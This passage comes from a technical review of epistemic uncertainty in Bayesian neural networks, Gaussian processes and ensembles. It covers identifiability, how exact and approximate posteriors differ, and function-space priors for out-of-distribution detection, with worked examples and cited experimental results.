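Young's construction has only two possible inputs, 0 and 1. A single hidden coin toss fixes every label at 1, while each label at 0 is a separate, independent toss. All the training inputs are at 0, so even a million labels give no information about the hidden toss. The best prediction at 1 stays at 50/50, and the mutual information between the label at 1 and the hidden toss stays at one bit (log 2 in Young's notation). All of this uncertainty is epistemic, because knowing the result of the hidden toss would determine the label, and observing one label at 1 would reveal that result.

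This example sets a common definition of epistemic uncertainty against the common measure of it. Kendall and Gal define it as uncertainty that enough data can explain away, and by that definition the uncertainty at 1 is not epistemic. Mutual information counts all of it as epistemic. Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both. One could reply that "enough data" means data of any kind, not just more of the same. Young accepts this, but points out that reducibility then depends on which data one is able to collect, and therefore divides uncertainty into three parts:

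- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows the hidden toss
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source can remove

Suppose a classifier has been trained only on photographs, and its posterior is uncertain about how to label pencil drawings. More photographs may never remove that uncertainty, but a few labelled drawings could.

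In the noisy version of the problem, if a label at 1 matches the hidden toss only 90% of the time, the mutual information at 1 stays at 0.53 bits however many labels we collect at 0. But by Young's bound, it falls below 0.01 bits after ten labels at 1.

If the training inputs overlap slightly with the unfamiliar ones, unlimited data can remove the uncertainty, but the amount available in practice may not. For example, if one training input in a million is at 1, unlimited data will eventually reveal the hidden toss. With 780,000 training inputs, however, the expected number at 1 is only 0.78, and at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains.

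More training data can increase this kind of uncertainty. In another of Young's examples, two GPs are identical between −3 and 3, where all the training inputs lie, but one varies more strongly outside that range. The training labels therefore provide no evidence about which GP is right. Before training, both predict a mean of zero at an input of 4. Labels near 3 then shift the two means by different amounts, so the predictions move apart. Going from 2 to 32 training inputs raised the mutual information between the label at 4 and the choice of GP from 0.017 to 0.021 bits. This increase is tiny and concerns only the choice between the GPs. Within each GP, more data still reduce the variance of the function.

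Young turns this result into a test. If the training data carry no information about the hidden variable, the mutual information can never fall as more data are added, so a significant fall shows that the data do carry some. The test gave the right answer in all ten trials on a prior with a hidden variable that the data could identify, and in all ten on a prior without one. It requires a known prior, and a flat curve is inconclusive because the mutual information may be falling too slowly to notice.

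### What the training data determine

Li and colleagues assume that unlimited data leave only one plausible function, while Young constructs a problem in which two remain. The two cases differ in identifiability, which is whether the data could in principle single out one function. Unlimited training data determine the function on the support of the training distribution. The uncertainty at an input x outside the support then disappears only if all the functions that the prior allows and that match it there also agree at x.

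Suppose the training inputs are −1 and +1. If the prior allows only lines through the origin, the function's values at those inputs determine its values everywhere else. This is no longer true if the prior allows both x and x³, because the two functions are equal at −1 and +1, so more data at those inputs cannot distinguish them.

Even in Li and colleagues' experiment, more training data would not necessarily remove the uncertainty on every input. The posterior for a weight narrows only if the weight affects the predictions for the training images. If some feature is always zero for airplanes, dogs and trucks, its weights keep their prior variance. The prediction for an unfamiliar image that activates this feature then stays uncertain, however large the training set is.

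*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that the condition concerns functions rather than weights. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and a network with spare units can split one unit's contribution between two. For example, a ReLU unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 2 contributes 4x when x is positive. Two units whose weights all equal √2 contribute 2x each, which gives the same total. The squared weights add up to 8 in both cases, so a Gaussian prior gives both versions the same density.

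For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Rügamer proves that the weights can stay uncertain with unlimited data even as the function's variance vanishes. In experiments with 64 to 16,384 training points, the variance of the weights stayed constant while the predictions converged to the true function. Li and colleagues' premise that the posterior over the weights collapses is therefore false for such networks, but their conclusion still holds if the data determine the function. The data did determine the function in Rügamer's experiments, but the inputs were drawn from a Gaussian. A Gaussian gives every region some probability, so no input lay outside the support.

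Outside the support, a ReLU network can behave as in Young's example. Suppose the training inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 and a spare hidden unit computes max(0, x − 2). Its output is zero at every training input, so more data from that interval can't constrain its outgoing weight. If that weight has a prior variance of 1, the unit adds 1 to the predictive variance at x = 3 and 64 at x = 10.

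### Smooth and rough Gaussian processes

For GPs, identifiability depends on how smooth the prior assumes the function to be. A kernel has the "no-empty-ball" property if the posterior variance at x can tend to zero only when training inputs come arbitrarily close to x. Vazquez and Bect defined this property in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) and returned to it in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* (2009). (Kriging is another name for GP regression.) They proved that Matérn kernels have the property and that the RBF kernel lacks it.

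To see why, take a smooth bump g that is zero at every training input but not at x. With noiseless labels, the posterior variance at x can never fall below

g(x)² / ‖g‖²

where the norm ‖g‖ measures how irregular g is by the standards of the kernel. Under a Matérn kernel, the bump has a finite norm, so some variance always remains. Under the RBF kernel, functions with a finite norm are so smooth that if one of them is zero throughout some region, it is zero everywhere. This excludes the bump. If the training inputs fill any region, however small, the RBF variance therefore tends to zero at every input.

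The difference appears even with a few training inputs. The table gives the posterior variance at an input of 2 when the labels are noiseless and the training inputs are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. When there is only one training input, it is at 1. The exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|), is the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, and the RBF kernel has a length scale of 1.

| Training inputs | RBF kernel | Exponential kernel |
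|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

Under the exponential kernel, only the nearest training input matters, so adding others between 0 and 1 has no effect. Under the RBF kernel, more labels give better estimates of the function's slope and curvature at the edge of the data, and these determine how the function continues.

This collapse is consistent with the earlier result that an RBF GP's variance stays close to its maximum far from the data, because the variance there shrinks extremely slowly when the labels are noisy. With a noise variance of 0.01, the earlier bound implies that halving the variance takes at least 360 million training inputs at five length scales from the data, and more than 10^41 at ten. An RBF GP can therefore be a useful novelty detector far from the data, even though unlimited data would reduce its variance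 to zero everywhere. Zero variance would be justified only if the true function were as smooth as the prior assumes.

### When an ensemble misses the remaining uncertainty

Even if the exact posterior stays uncertain at an unfamiliar input, the networks in an ensemble may agree there. Young proves this for networks trained, like TabPFN, on many simulated datasets. In the problem with the hidden toss, predicting 50/50 at input 1 gives the lowest expected loss, so every well-trained network does so whatever its starting weights. The disagreement between the networks tends to zero, although the mutual information is still one bit.

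Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version, where the true value is 0.53 bits. The measured disagreement was 0.33 bits early in training and 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training. Predictive entropy would still flag the input, because all the networks predict 50/50. Only the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is wrong, because the uncertainty is classed as aleatoric, as it would be for a blurred photograph of an animal.

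A second theorem covers linear models with more weights than training points, trained by gradient descent until they fit noiseless labels exactly. Training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. In all other directions, each model in the ensemble keeps its random starting weights. If the starting weights have standard deviation α and the prior has standard deviation τ, the ensemble's variance outside the spanned directions is (α/τ)² times the exact posterior variance. Doubling α therefore quadruples the apparent uncertainty there, even with the same training data. In an experiment with 60 weights and 20 training points, ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

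Young concludes that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. The second theorem is only a limited problem for OOD detection, because the factor (α/τ)² is the same at every input. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs exactly as the posterior does and has the same AUROC. A fixed threshold on the variance would still be unreliable.

### Larger models disagree less

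Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger models had lower epistemic uncertainty, both for ensembles of ten networks and for Monte Carlo dropout. We might expect the reverse, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. The study varied the width of the hidden layers and the number of training images. On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where the researchers had expected it to peak. They named this the "epistemic uncertainty hole".

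Fellaji and Pennerath also used epistemic uncertainty to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot, while large networks trained on a lot of data detected the house numbers well. More training data improved detection for large networks and worsened it for small ones, so Li and colleagues' claim that detection gets worse with more data does not hold in general. They could not explain why the small networks failed.

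In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) proposes that a wide network acts like an ensemble because it averages over many internal units. This averaging can hide disagreement. Suppose there are two possible labels, and half of all trained networks give them probabilities of 99% and 1% for an airplane, while the other half give the reverse. The mutual information between the label and the choice of network is 0.92 bits. If we average the networks in random groups of 100, each group predicts about 50/50, and the mutual information between the label and the choice of group is only about 0.007 bits. The individual networks disagree as much as before, but nearly all of that disagreement is now within the groups, where averaging removes it.

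Kirsch proved that disagreement between groups of networks vanishes as the groups grow, and measured the effect on 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Combining the networks into fewer, larger groups lowered the mutual information on images of house numbers and made out-of-distribution detection modestly worse.

Whether wide networks average internally in this way is less certain. Kirsch extracted ten subnetworks from a single wide network trained on MNIST, and they disagreed almost as much as a real ensemble of the same width. Kirsch acknowledges that this fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. For regression on random features, *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves the related result that an infinite ensemble of overparametrised models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

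Kirsch also cites a theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function regardless of their starting weights. In Young's linear example, this would happen only with a starting scale of zero. The exact posterior of an infinitely wide BNN generally has positive variance away from the training data, so Bayes' rule does not require uncertainty to vanish as width grows.

Detection can improve even when disagreement falls. In Kirsch's experiments on MNIST, wider networks had lower mutual information but detected pictures of clothing slightly better. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters and held out three classes as OOD. Larger networks detected these classes better, even though the epistemic share of their uncertainty fell to about 20%.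 The aleatoric term was often a better detector than the epistemic term.

Part of this fall follows from arithmetic. Suppose nine of ten networks are certain of "cat" and the tenth gives "dog" a probability of 0.1. The expected entropy (the aleatoric term) is 0.047 bits, and the mutual information (the epistemic term) is only 0.034 bits. Christensen and colleagues show that when a finite ensemble is confident enough, the epistemic term must be smaller than the aleatoric one. Adding more networks weakens this constraint, and in their experiments it raised the epistemic share and improved detection.

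In other cases, the networks learn the same function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained networks for processing graphs (sets of nodes joined by links) ended up with different weights but made nearly the same predictions, which Rügamer's analysis allows.

Disagreement can also persist at large scales. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty on both in-distribution and OOD inputs changes predictably with dataset and model size. They conclude that even very large datasets typically leave a non-negligible amount of epistemic uncertainty.

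Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement among the models in an ensemble by how much better the ensemble predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) than its members do on average. Making the models ten times larger reduced disagreement by only about 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. In models they trained themselves, more data had little effect on disagreement after an initial phase. Disagreement was higher on specialised text, such as chess games and computer-checked proofs, than on ordinary web text. It was lower when the members shared more of their training before branching off.

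Ravanbakhsh and colleagues distinguish this "visible" uncertainty, the disagreement among the models, from an "invisible" part, the error that remains after combining their predictions. The invisible part includes errors that all the models share because none of them can represent the true pattern. As the models grew, the invisible part shrank faster than the disagreement, so disagreement made up a growing share of the total. But a shared error, such as the one the straight-line model makes when the labels follow x³, causes no disagreement, however large it is.

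## Is the posterior at fault, or the way it is approximated?

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so anyone who expects Bayesian uncertainty to flag unfamiliar inputs can blame any failure on the approximation. Smith and Gal blamed it when dropout left regions of low uncertainty away from the handwritten digits. Researchers can test this explanation by improving only the inference and keeping the network and the prior fixed. In small regression networks, two popular approximations cause a serious failure that does not occur with the exact posterior. In image classifiers, however, much more accurate inference has improved out-of-distribution detection only a little.

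### How each method stands in for the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses only the product p(D | w) p(w), so it doesn't require the unknown p(D). It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where more plausible settings lie lower. In each round, the sampler pushes the particle in a random direction and follows its path in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point, with a probability that corrects for the errors of the small steps. After a rejection, the particle returns to where it began the round. After enough rounds, the recorded positions are samples from the exact posterior, but every small step requires a gradient over the whole training set. Stochastic-gradient samplers use a small batch of data at each step and usually skip the correction, which makes them much faster but biases their samples.

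Mean-field variational inference gives every weight an independent Gaussian. It adjusts the means and variances to maximise

E log p(D | w) − KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) )

where q is the product of these Gaussians and E is an average over q. The first term is higher when the sampled networks fit the labels, and the second keeps q close to the prior. The maximum is the member of this family with the smallest KL divergence from q to the posterior. Because the weights are independent under q, a change in one weight can never compensate for a change in another.

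Monte Carlo dropout is even less flexible. In each sample, a hidden unit's outgoing weights either keep their trained values or are all zero, and the modeller usually fixes the probability of each outcome in advance.

A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks as posterior samples. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) note in *Position* that this approximation is valid only in special cases. Young's theorems describe two ways it fails.

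### Confidence in the gap between two clusters

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained small networks on noisy sine-wave data whose inputs lay in two separate clusters. HMC gave wide error bars in the gap between the clusters, while mean-field inference gave error bars about as narrow there as at the data. The network and the prior were the same, so the approximation must have caused the difference.

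In a follow-up, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no amount of tuning can fix this. Suppose the first layer's weights are fixed, as they are in the usual form of dropout, and let hᵢ(x) be the output of hidden unit i. If the output weights wᵢ and the bias b are independent, the variance of the function is

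Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

Each hᵢ(x) is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other, so its square is convex, and so is the sum of these squares. A convex function cannot be low at two points and higher between them.

A posterior can be uncertain in a gap between training inputs only if the weights vary together. Suppose the training inputs are −1 and +1 and the hidden units compute max(0, x + 1), max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1). With output weights of t, −2t and t, the function is a tent that has height t at 0 and returns to zero at both training inputs. If t has variance 1, the function has variance 1 at 0 and none at the training inputs. If the three weights were independent but had the same variances of 1, 4 and 1, the function's variance at +1 would rise to 8. To bring it down to 0.01, a mean-field method has to shrink the variances of the weights, which leaves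 a variance of at most 0.0025 at 0.

When the first layer's weights are random too, as in full mean-field inference, the variance need not be convex. Foong and colleagues proved a weaker bound for certain lines, including those through the origin. If an input lies between two others on such a line and is closer to the origin than both, its variance is at most the sum of their variances.

We can compare these bounds with exact posteriors using the GP variance formula. The table uses training inputs at −1 and +1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The ReLU network has one infinitely wide hidden layer, with weight and bias variances of 1, and the RBF kernel has a length scale of 1. Both approximations match the exact variance at the training inputs.

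| Posterior | Variance at −1 and +1 | Variance at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, dropout | 0.01 | at most 0.01 |
| ReLU network, mean-field | 0.01 | at most 0.02 |
| ReLU network, exact | 0.01 | 0.086 |
| RBF GP, exact | 0.01 | 0.36 |

If the OOD inputs are all at 0, ranking by the exact ReLU variance gives an AUROC of 1. Ranking by the dropout variance gives at most 0.5, because that variance is convex and so cannot be higher at 0, the midpoint, than at both training inputs. Mean-field inference could still rank the inputs correctly, but with little margin.

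Foong and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-dimensional test with 50 hidden units. HMC and the infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with much higher variance in the gap than at the data, while both approximations gave no higher variance in the gap than at the data. These results are compatible with D'Angelo and Henning's maps, where the ReLU network's uncertainty did not follow the clusters, because uncertainty can rise in a gap and still be a poor guide to where the data are. In the table, the exact ReLU posterior keeps only about 6% of its prior variance at 0, compared with 36% for the RBF GP.

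The theorems do not cover deeper networks, but the problem often remains. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, either approximation can match any continuous mean and variance functions on a bounded region as closely as desired. In practice, training did not find such solutions. The standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Even when they started from weights that reproduced the uncertainty in the gap, further training removed it. The variational objective therefore contributes to the problem, as does the restricted family of distributions.

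The failure can do practical harm. Foong and colleagues used a dataset of 11,934 measurements from a ship's propulsion system, with 14 input features. They started each model with five labelled points and then added 50 more, always choosing the input where the model's variance was highest. The table gives the test error for networks with one hidden layer, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

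| Inference | Inputs chosen by variance | Inputs chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The inputs form clusters, so good selection requires identifying the clusters that have not yet been sampled. Selection using the exact posterior included points from every cluster. Selection using mean-field inference included too many points from the outer clusters and none from those nearest the centre, and it performed much worse than random selection. With four hidden layers, mean-field inference performed about as well as random selection, but still much worse than exact inference.

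The earlier study by Foong and colleagues used the same data, sorting the measurements by one feature and holding out the middle third for testing. A single trained network scored dozens or hundreds of nats worse in log-likelihood than a Laplace approximation, and mean-field inference was about as bad. (A score 10 nats lower means a probability density about 22,000 times lower.) *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) confirms both failures.

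Fixing this overconfidence doesn't require a distribution over every weight. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022), HMC over only the first hidden layer's weights captured the uncertainty in a gap in the training data as well as HMC over all the weights, and ran about seven times faster. With mean-field inference, treating only the output layer as random gave far more uncertainty in the gap than treating every layer as random. On tabular data with the middle tenth held out, HMC's predictions for the gap improved and then got worse as the researchers sampled more of the network.

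### Near-exact sampling on photographs

Results on small regression problems don't show whether better inference would help an image classifier. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to run HMC on modern networks. Their main image classifier was ResNet-20-FRN, a 20-layer convolutional network. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one training image depend on others, and they replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function, which helped the sampler. They trained the classifier on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10 and, separately, on the same number from CIFAR-100. They used a different network for film reviews.

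Drawing each sample for CIFAR-10 took 70,248 small steps and about an hour. The researchers ran three chains (independent sequences of samples), discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The total computation equalled more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network.

They used the confidence of the averaged prediction to detect unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, which uses distances between image features, are specialised detectors.

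| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC beat the ensemble on both datasets, so better inference helped. But it closed only about a fifth of the gap between the ensemble and the Mahalanobis method on house numbers, and about a seventh on CIFAR-100. The comparison doesn't include variational inference or a single ordinary network, but in Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.958 on house numbers. That network had a different architecture and training procedure, which can evidently matter more than the quality of the inference.

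These scores don't isolate epistemic uncertainty, and one observation suggests that it might have detected out-of-distribution inputs poorly. For some ordinary test photographs, the predicted probability of the true class switched between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from sample to sample within a chain. The mutual information for those photographs must be high, although they come from the training distribution, whereas D'Angelo and Henning's assumption requires the plausible networks to agree on familiar inputs.

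Izmailov and colleagues also measured how often methods that need less computation chose the same class as HMC, on ordinary test images and on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 80.9% |
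| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 72.0% |

Mean-field inference was further from HMC than the ensemble was, although people usually regard ensembles as less Bayesian. One likely reason is that mean-field inference treats the weights as independent. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found clear correlations in the HMC samples between weights in the middle layers, but few in the first layers.

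Every method agreed less with HMC on corrupted images, so the approximations to the posterior are worst on the unusual inputs a detector is meant to flag. Yet the ensemble detected CIFAR-100 images almost as well as HMC did. A method can therefore differ noticeably from the posterior and still detect unusual inputs about as well as HMC does.

### Is the near-exact posterior exact enough?

A defender of the posterior can reply that even sampling on 512 chips did not reach the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues admit that nobody can prove a sampler has converged. They used the standard check, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images passed. Some individual weights failed the check badly, but this matters less because different weights can produce the same function.

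Sharma and colleagues repeated the comparison on corrupted images, with less favourable results. All three chains chose the same class for 90% of ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Random variation cannot explain the disagreement, because sets of samples redrawn from a single chain agreed on more than 94% of images in every case. Each chain had evidently failed to sample parts of the posterior that matter for unusual inputs, and further chains would probably reach more of them.

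This gives the defence some support. Pooling more chains would probably reveal more disagreement about corrupted images, so the exact posterior may be more uncertain about unfamiliar images than the HMC approximation was. But disagreement about ordinary images could also increase, and detection would improve only if uncertainty rose more on the unfamiliar ones.

### Small training sets

Bayesian methods should have the clearest advantage when data are scarce, because the posterior is then wide. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on at most 5,000 images. They used mean-field variational inference and drew 500 networks from each approximate posterior.

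Only one of their scores, mutual information, measures posterior uncertainty alone. Predictive entropy combines it with aleatoric uncertainty. The other Bayesian scores average the logits of the sampled networks and use the result to compute quantities such as the largest logit or the distance to the nearest training images in logit space. Averaging discards the disagreement between networks. If one network gives "cat" a logit of 10 and another gives it 0, the average is 5, the same as if both had given 5.

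The table gives the average AUROC over four OOD datasets.

| Score | MNIST, 1,000 images: ordinary / Bayesian | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images: ordinary / Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.733 / 0.918 | 0.905 / 0.912 |
| Mutual information | – / 0.904 | – / 0.687 |
| Largest logit | 0.504 / 0.935 | 0.907 / 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.854 / 0.865 | 0.818 / 0.813 |
| Nearest neighbours, using classes | 0.870 / 0.938 | 0.903 / 0.909 |

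On MNIST the Bayesian networks were much better detectors. They were also better classifiers, with an accuracy of 95.2% against 88.3%, so part of the gain may come from a better fit. A better fit can't explain all of it, because with 5,000 training images the accuracies were much closer, at 97.9% and 97.0%, and entropy still had an average AUROC of 0.956 for the Bayesian networks and 0.794 for the ordinary one. However, the study compares an average over 500 networks with a single network. Without a deep ensemble in the comparison, we can't tell whether the gain comes from Bayesian inference or from averaging alone.

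On CIFAR-10, Raina and Schmah started from a network trained on ImageNet and centred the prior on its weights. Most Bayesian scores were only slightly better than the ordinary network's, and mutual information was far worse than the ordinary network's entropy. They attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior, since mutual information did well on MNIST with a more flexible one. But the two experiments also differ in their images, architecture and use of pretraining, so the cause remains uncertain.

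We can learn little about exact posteriors from either experiment. The MNIST experiments used the mean-field approximation and also multiplied the KL term in the objective by 0.1, which is roughly equivalent to counting every training image ten times. The best scores also worked because of the averaged logits rather than disagreement, so the study is stronger evidence for using Bayesian networks for detection than for using epistemic uncertainty.

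### Sampling larger networks

Sampling has become much faster since 2021. Sommer and Rügamer report that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the initial training, whereas it used to take 10 to 100 times as long. The speedup comes mainly from starting many short chains at networks trained in the ordinary way. Prediction can still take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network, because every sampled network has to process each input.

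Researchers have sampled from posteriors over 11 million to 218 million network weights. On CIFAR-10, sampling a network with 11.2 million weights gave slightly better probabilities than a deep ensemble, with an average log-likelihood of −0.26 against −0.30. For a vision transformer with 22 million weights, the figures were −0.77 and −0.99, at the same accuracy. These results show that sampling improves predictions on familiar images, but they do not measure how well it detects out-of-distribution ones.

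The only detection result in the collection comes from *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024), which fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 and used Samoan text as the OOD data. Ten samplers running in parallel achieved an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for ordinary fine-tuning. Epistemic uncertainty separated the Samoan text more clearly than total uncertainty did, in line with the original expectation.

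This is the best large-scale evidence for the defence, but the baseline was a single model, so averaging may again explain part of the gain. When the researchers took their samples one after another from a single run, epistemic uncertainty did not improve. This suggests that the useful disagreement came from separate runs, which a deep ensemble also has. *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) proposes sampling only the last layer of a language model to save compute. Even exact sampling of that layer would miss any novelty that the earlier layers fail to represent.

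### What better inference would change

The example with training inputs at −1 and +1 separates two possible causes of misplaced confidence, approximate inference and the prior. Replacing dropout with exact inference raises the ReLU network's variance at 0 from at most 0.01 to 0.086. Raising it to 0.36 requires a different prior, such as the RBF GP's. Better inference would also restore the uncertainty that ensembles lose in Young's problem with the hidden coin toss.

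A better approximation would not help where the exact posterior is too confident, as D'Angelo and Henning found for some pictures of clothing, and it can't recover functions that the prior excludes. Henning and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks often detect unfamiliar inputs only marginally better than networks without epistemic uncertainty, and they doubt that approximate inference is the only reason.

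Approximation can also make a posterior look better than it is. Foong and colleagues point out that an unreasonable prior and a poor approximation could together produce useful uncertainty that has little to do with the exact posterior. Dropout's successes, such as Kendall and Gal's results, and its failures are therefore both weak evidence about whether exact posteriors detect unfamiliar scenes. For wide networks on small regression problems, researchers can check whether the approximation is at fault by comparing it with the exact posterior of the infinitely wide network. If both give low uncertainty for an unfamiliar input, researchers need to change the prior or the architecture.

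## Can a prior be chosen that flags unfamiliar inputs, and what does it cost?

If the prior determines where a posterior stays uncertain, a modeller could choose one that flags unfamiliar inputs. The training labels leave much of that choice open. D'Angelo and Henning used HMC to fit the same network to the same one-dimensional data under two Gaussian priors on the weights, one with a variance that shrank as the layers widened and one with a fixed variance. Both posteriors fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different.

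The earlier ReLU network without biases shows how this happens. It has one training input at 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. Suppose it has 100 hidden units, enough for the GP formula to be a fair approximation. The earlier kernel then corresponds to an output-weight variance of 1/100. Raising that variance to 1 multiplies the function's prior variance by 100 at every input.

| Input | Posterior variance, output weights 1/100 | Posterior variance, output weights 1 |
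|---|---|---|
| 1 (training input) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 50 |

The prior hardly matters on the right, because the label determines the slope. There are no data on the left, so the variance there depends entirely on the prior the modeller chose. A variance-based detector missed the input −0.1 under the narrow prior, but that input now stands out clearly.

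### Priors over functions

People may well have an opinion about how a network's output should behave, though few have one about how large a weight should be. For example, they may believe that the output should vary smoothly and that its uncertainty should return to a high level away from the data. A function-space prior, usually a Gaussian process, lets them state this directly. The remaining problem is to make a neural network follow that prior.

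One way is to tune the prior on the weights until functions drawn from the network resemble functions drawn from the GP, as *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) does. It measures the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, which requires only samples from both. The paper reports consistent improvements over other ways of choosing priors, including under covariate shift and in active learning. The ridgelet prior, which D'Angelo and Henning credit to Matsubara and colleagues, is instead a weight prior constructed so that the network's distribution over functions approaches a given GP as the network grows.

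Another way is to leave the weights alone and change what variational inference optimises. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, maximise

E log p(D | f) − KL( q(f) ‖ p(f) )

where p(f) is the prior over functions and q(f) is the distribution over functions that the network produces. The second term compares two distributions over infinitely many function values, which nobody can compute directly. Sun and colleagues proved that it equals the largest divergence (strictly, the supremum) one can find by comparing function values at a finite set of inputs. In practice they compare the two distributions at a limited number of inputs, which they call a measurement set.

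The choice of these inputs mattered. Sun and colleagues first searched for the inputs where the network and the prior differed most, as the theorem suggests, but the resulting networks generalised badly. The search tends to end near the training data, where the labels have moved the network furthest from the prior, so nothing makes the network follow the prior elsewhere. They switched to a mixture of training inputs and random points from the region where they wanted predictions. In most experiments this region was a box that extended beyond the range of the training inputs by half the width of that range on each side.

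With that change, the network's predictions came very close to those of a GP with the same prior, though with slightly too little uncertainty. The training data were 20 noisy points from a sine wave, with a gap in the middle. The result held for an RBF prior and for one that included a periodic pattern. The data ran from −2 to 2 and the measurement points from −5 to 5.

D'Angelo and Henning point out that all these methods, like networks trained to imitate a stationary GP, produce the desired behaviour only on a set of inputs that someone has specified in advance. In their illustration, a network with 3,000 hidden units has a ridgelet prior that matches a GP only between two bounds.

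Choosing where to draw measurement points is a small inconvenience with a single input variable, because we can use a wide interval. It is much harder with images. If we drew the points uniformly from a box in the 784-dimensional space of small digit images, practically all of them would look like television static. The network would learn to be uncertain about static, but whether it would also become uncertain about a picture of a shoe would depend on how it generalises, which the prior was supposed to determine.

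Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, made the approach practical for large networks. They replace the network with a linear approximation around its average weights, so that the function values become Gaussian and the divergence has an exact formula. They then draw several sets of inputs from a "context distribution" and keep the largest divergence, an estimate they call crude. The method lets a modeller ask explicitly for high uncertainty away from the training data. They report that it detects shifted inputs better than a wide range of other methods and is also more accurate. But the modeller still has to supply the context distribution, which determines which inputs count as away from the training data.

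### From context points to outliers

A method that needs a list of inputs on which to be uncertain is hard to distinguish from one that trains on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* by describing their prior as "pseudo-data". They make unfamiliar inputs by adding random noise to the training inputs, and add a penalty to the training loss unless the sampled networks disagree widely about these noisy inputs. A wide Gaussian sets the amount of disagreement. They centre it on the original input's label, so the average prediction can still carry over to the noisy input while the uncertainty grows.

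The method assumes that uncertainty imposed just outside the data will spread to everything further out. Hafner and colleagues support this with a one-dimensional example, with labels only in two bands of a sine wave. An ordinary variational BNN was overconfident outside the bands, and the same network with the new prior was not. They also tested the method on flight-delay records with eight input variables, starting from 10 labels and letting the model choose more. As labels accumulated, the ordinary BNN's predictive score on test flights steadily worsened, but the noise-contrastive version's did not. When both were trained on all 700,000 flights, their predictive scores were identical, and the errors were 24.59 minutes without the prior and 24.71 with it.

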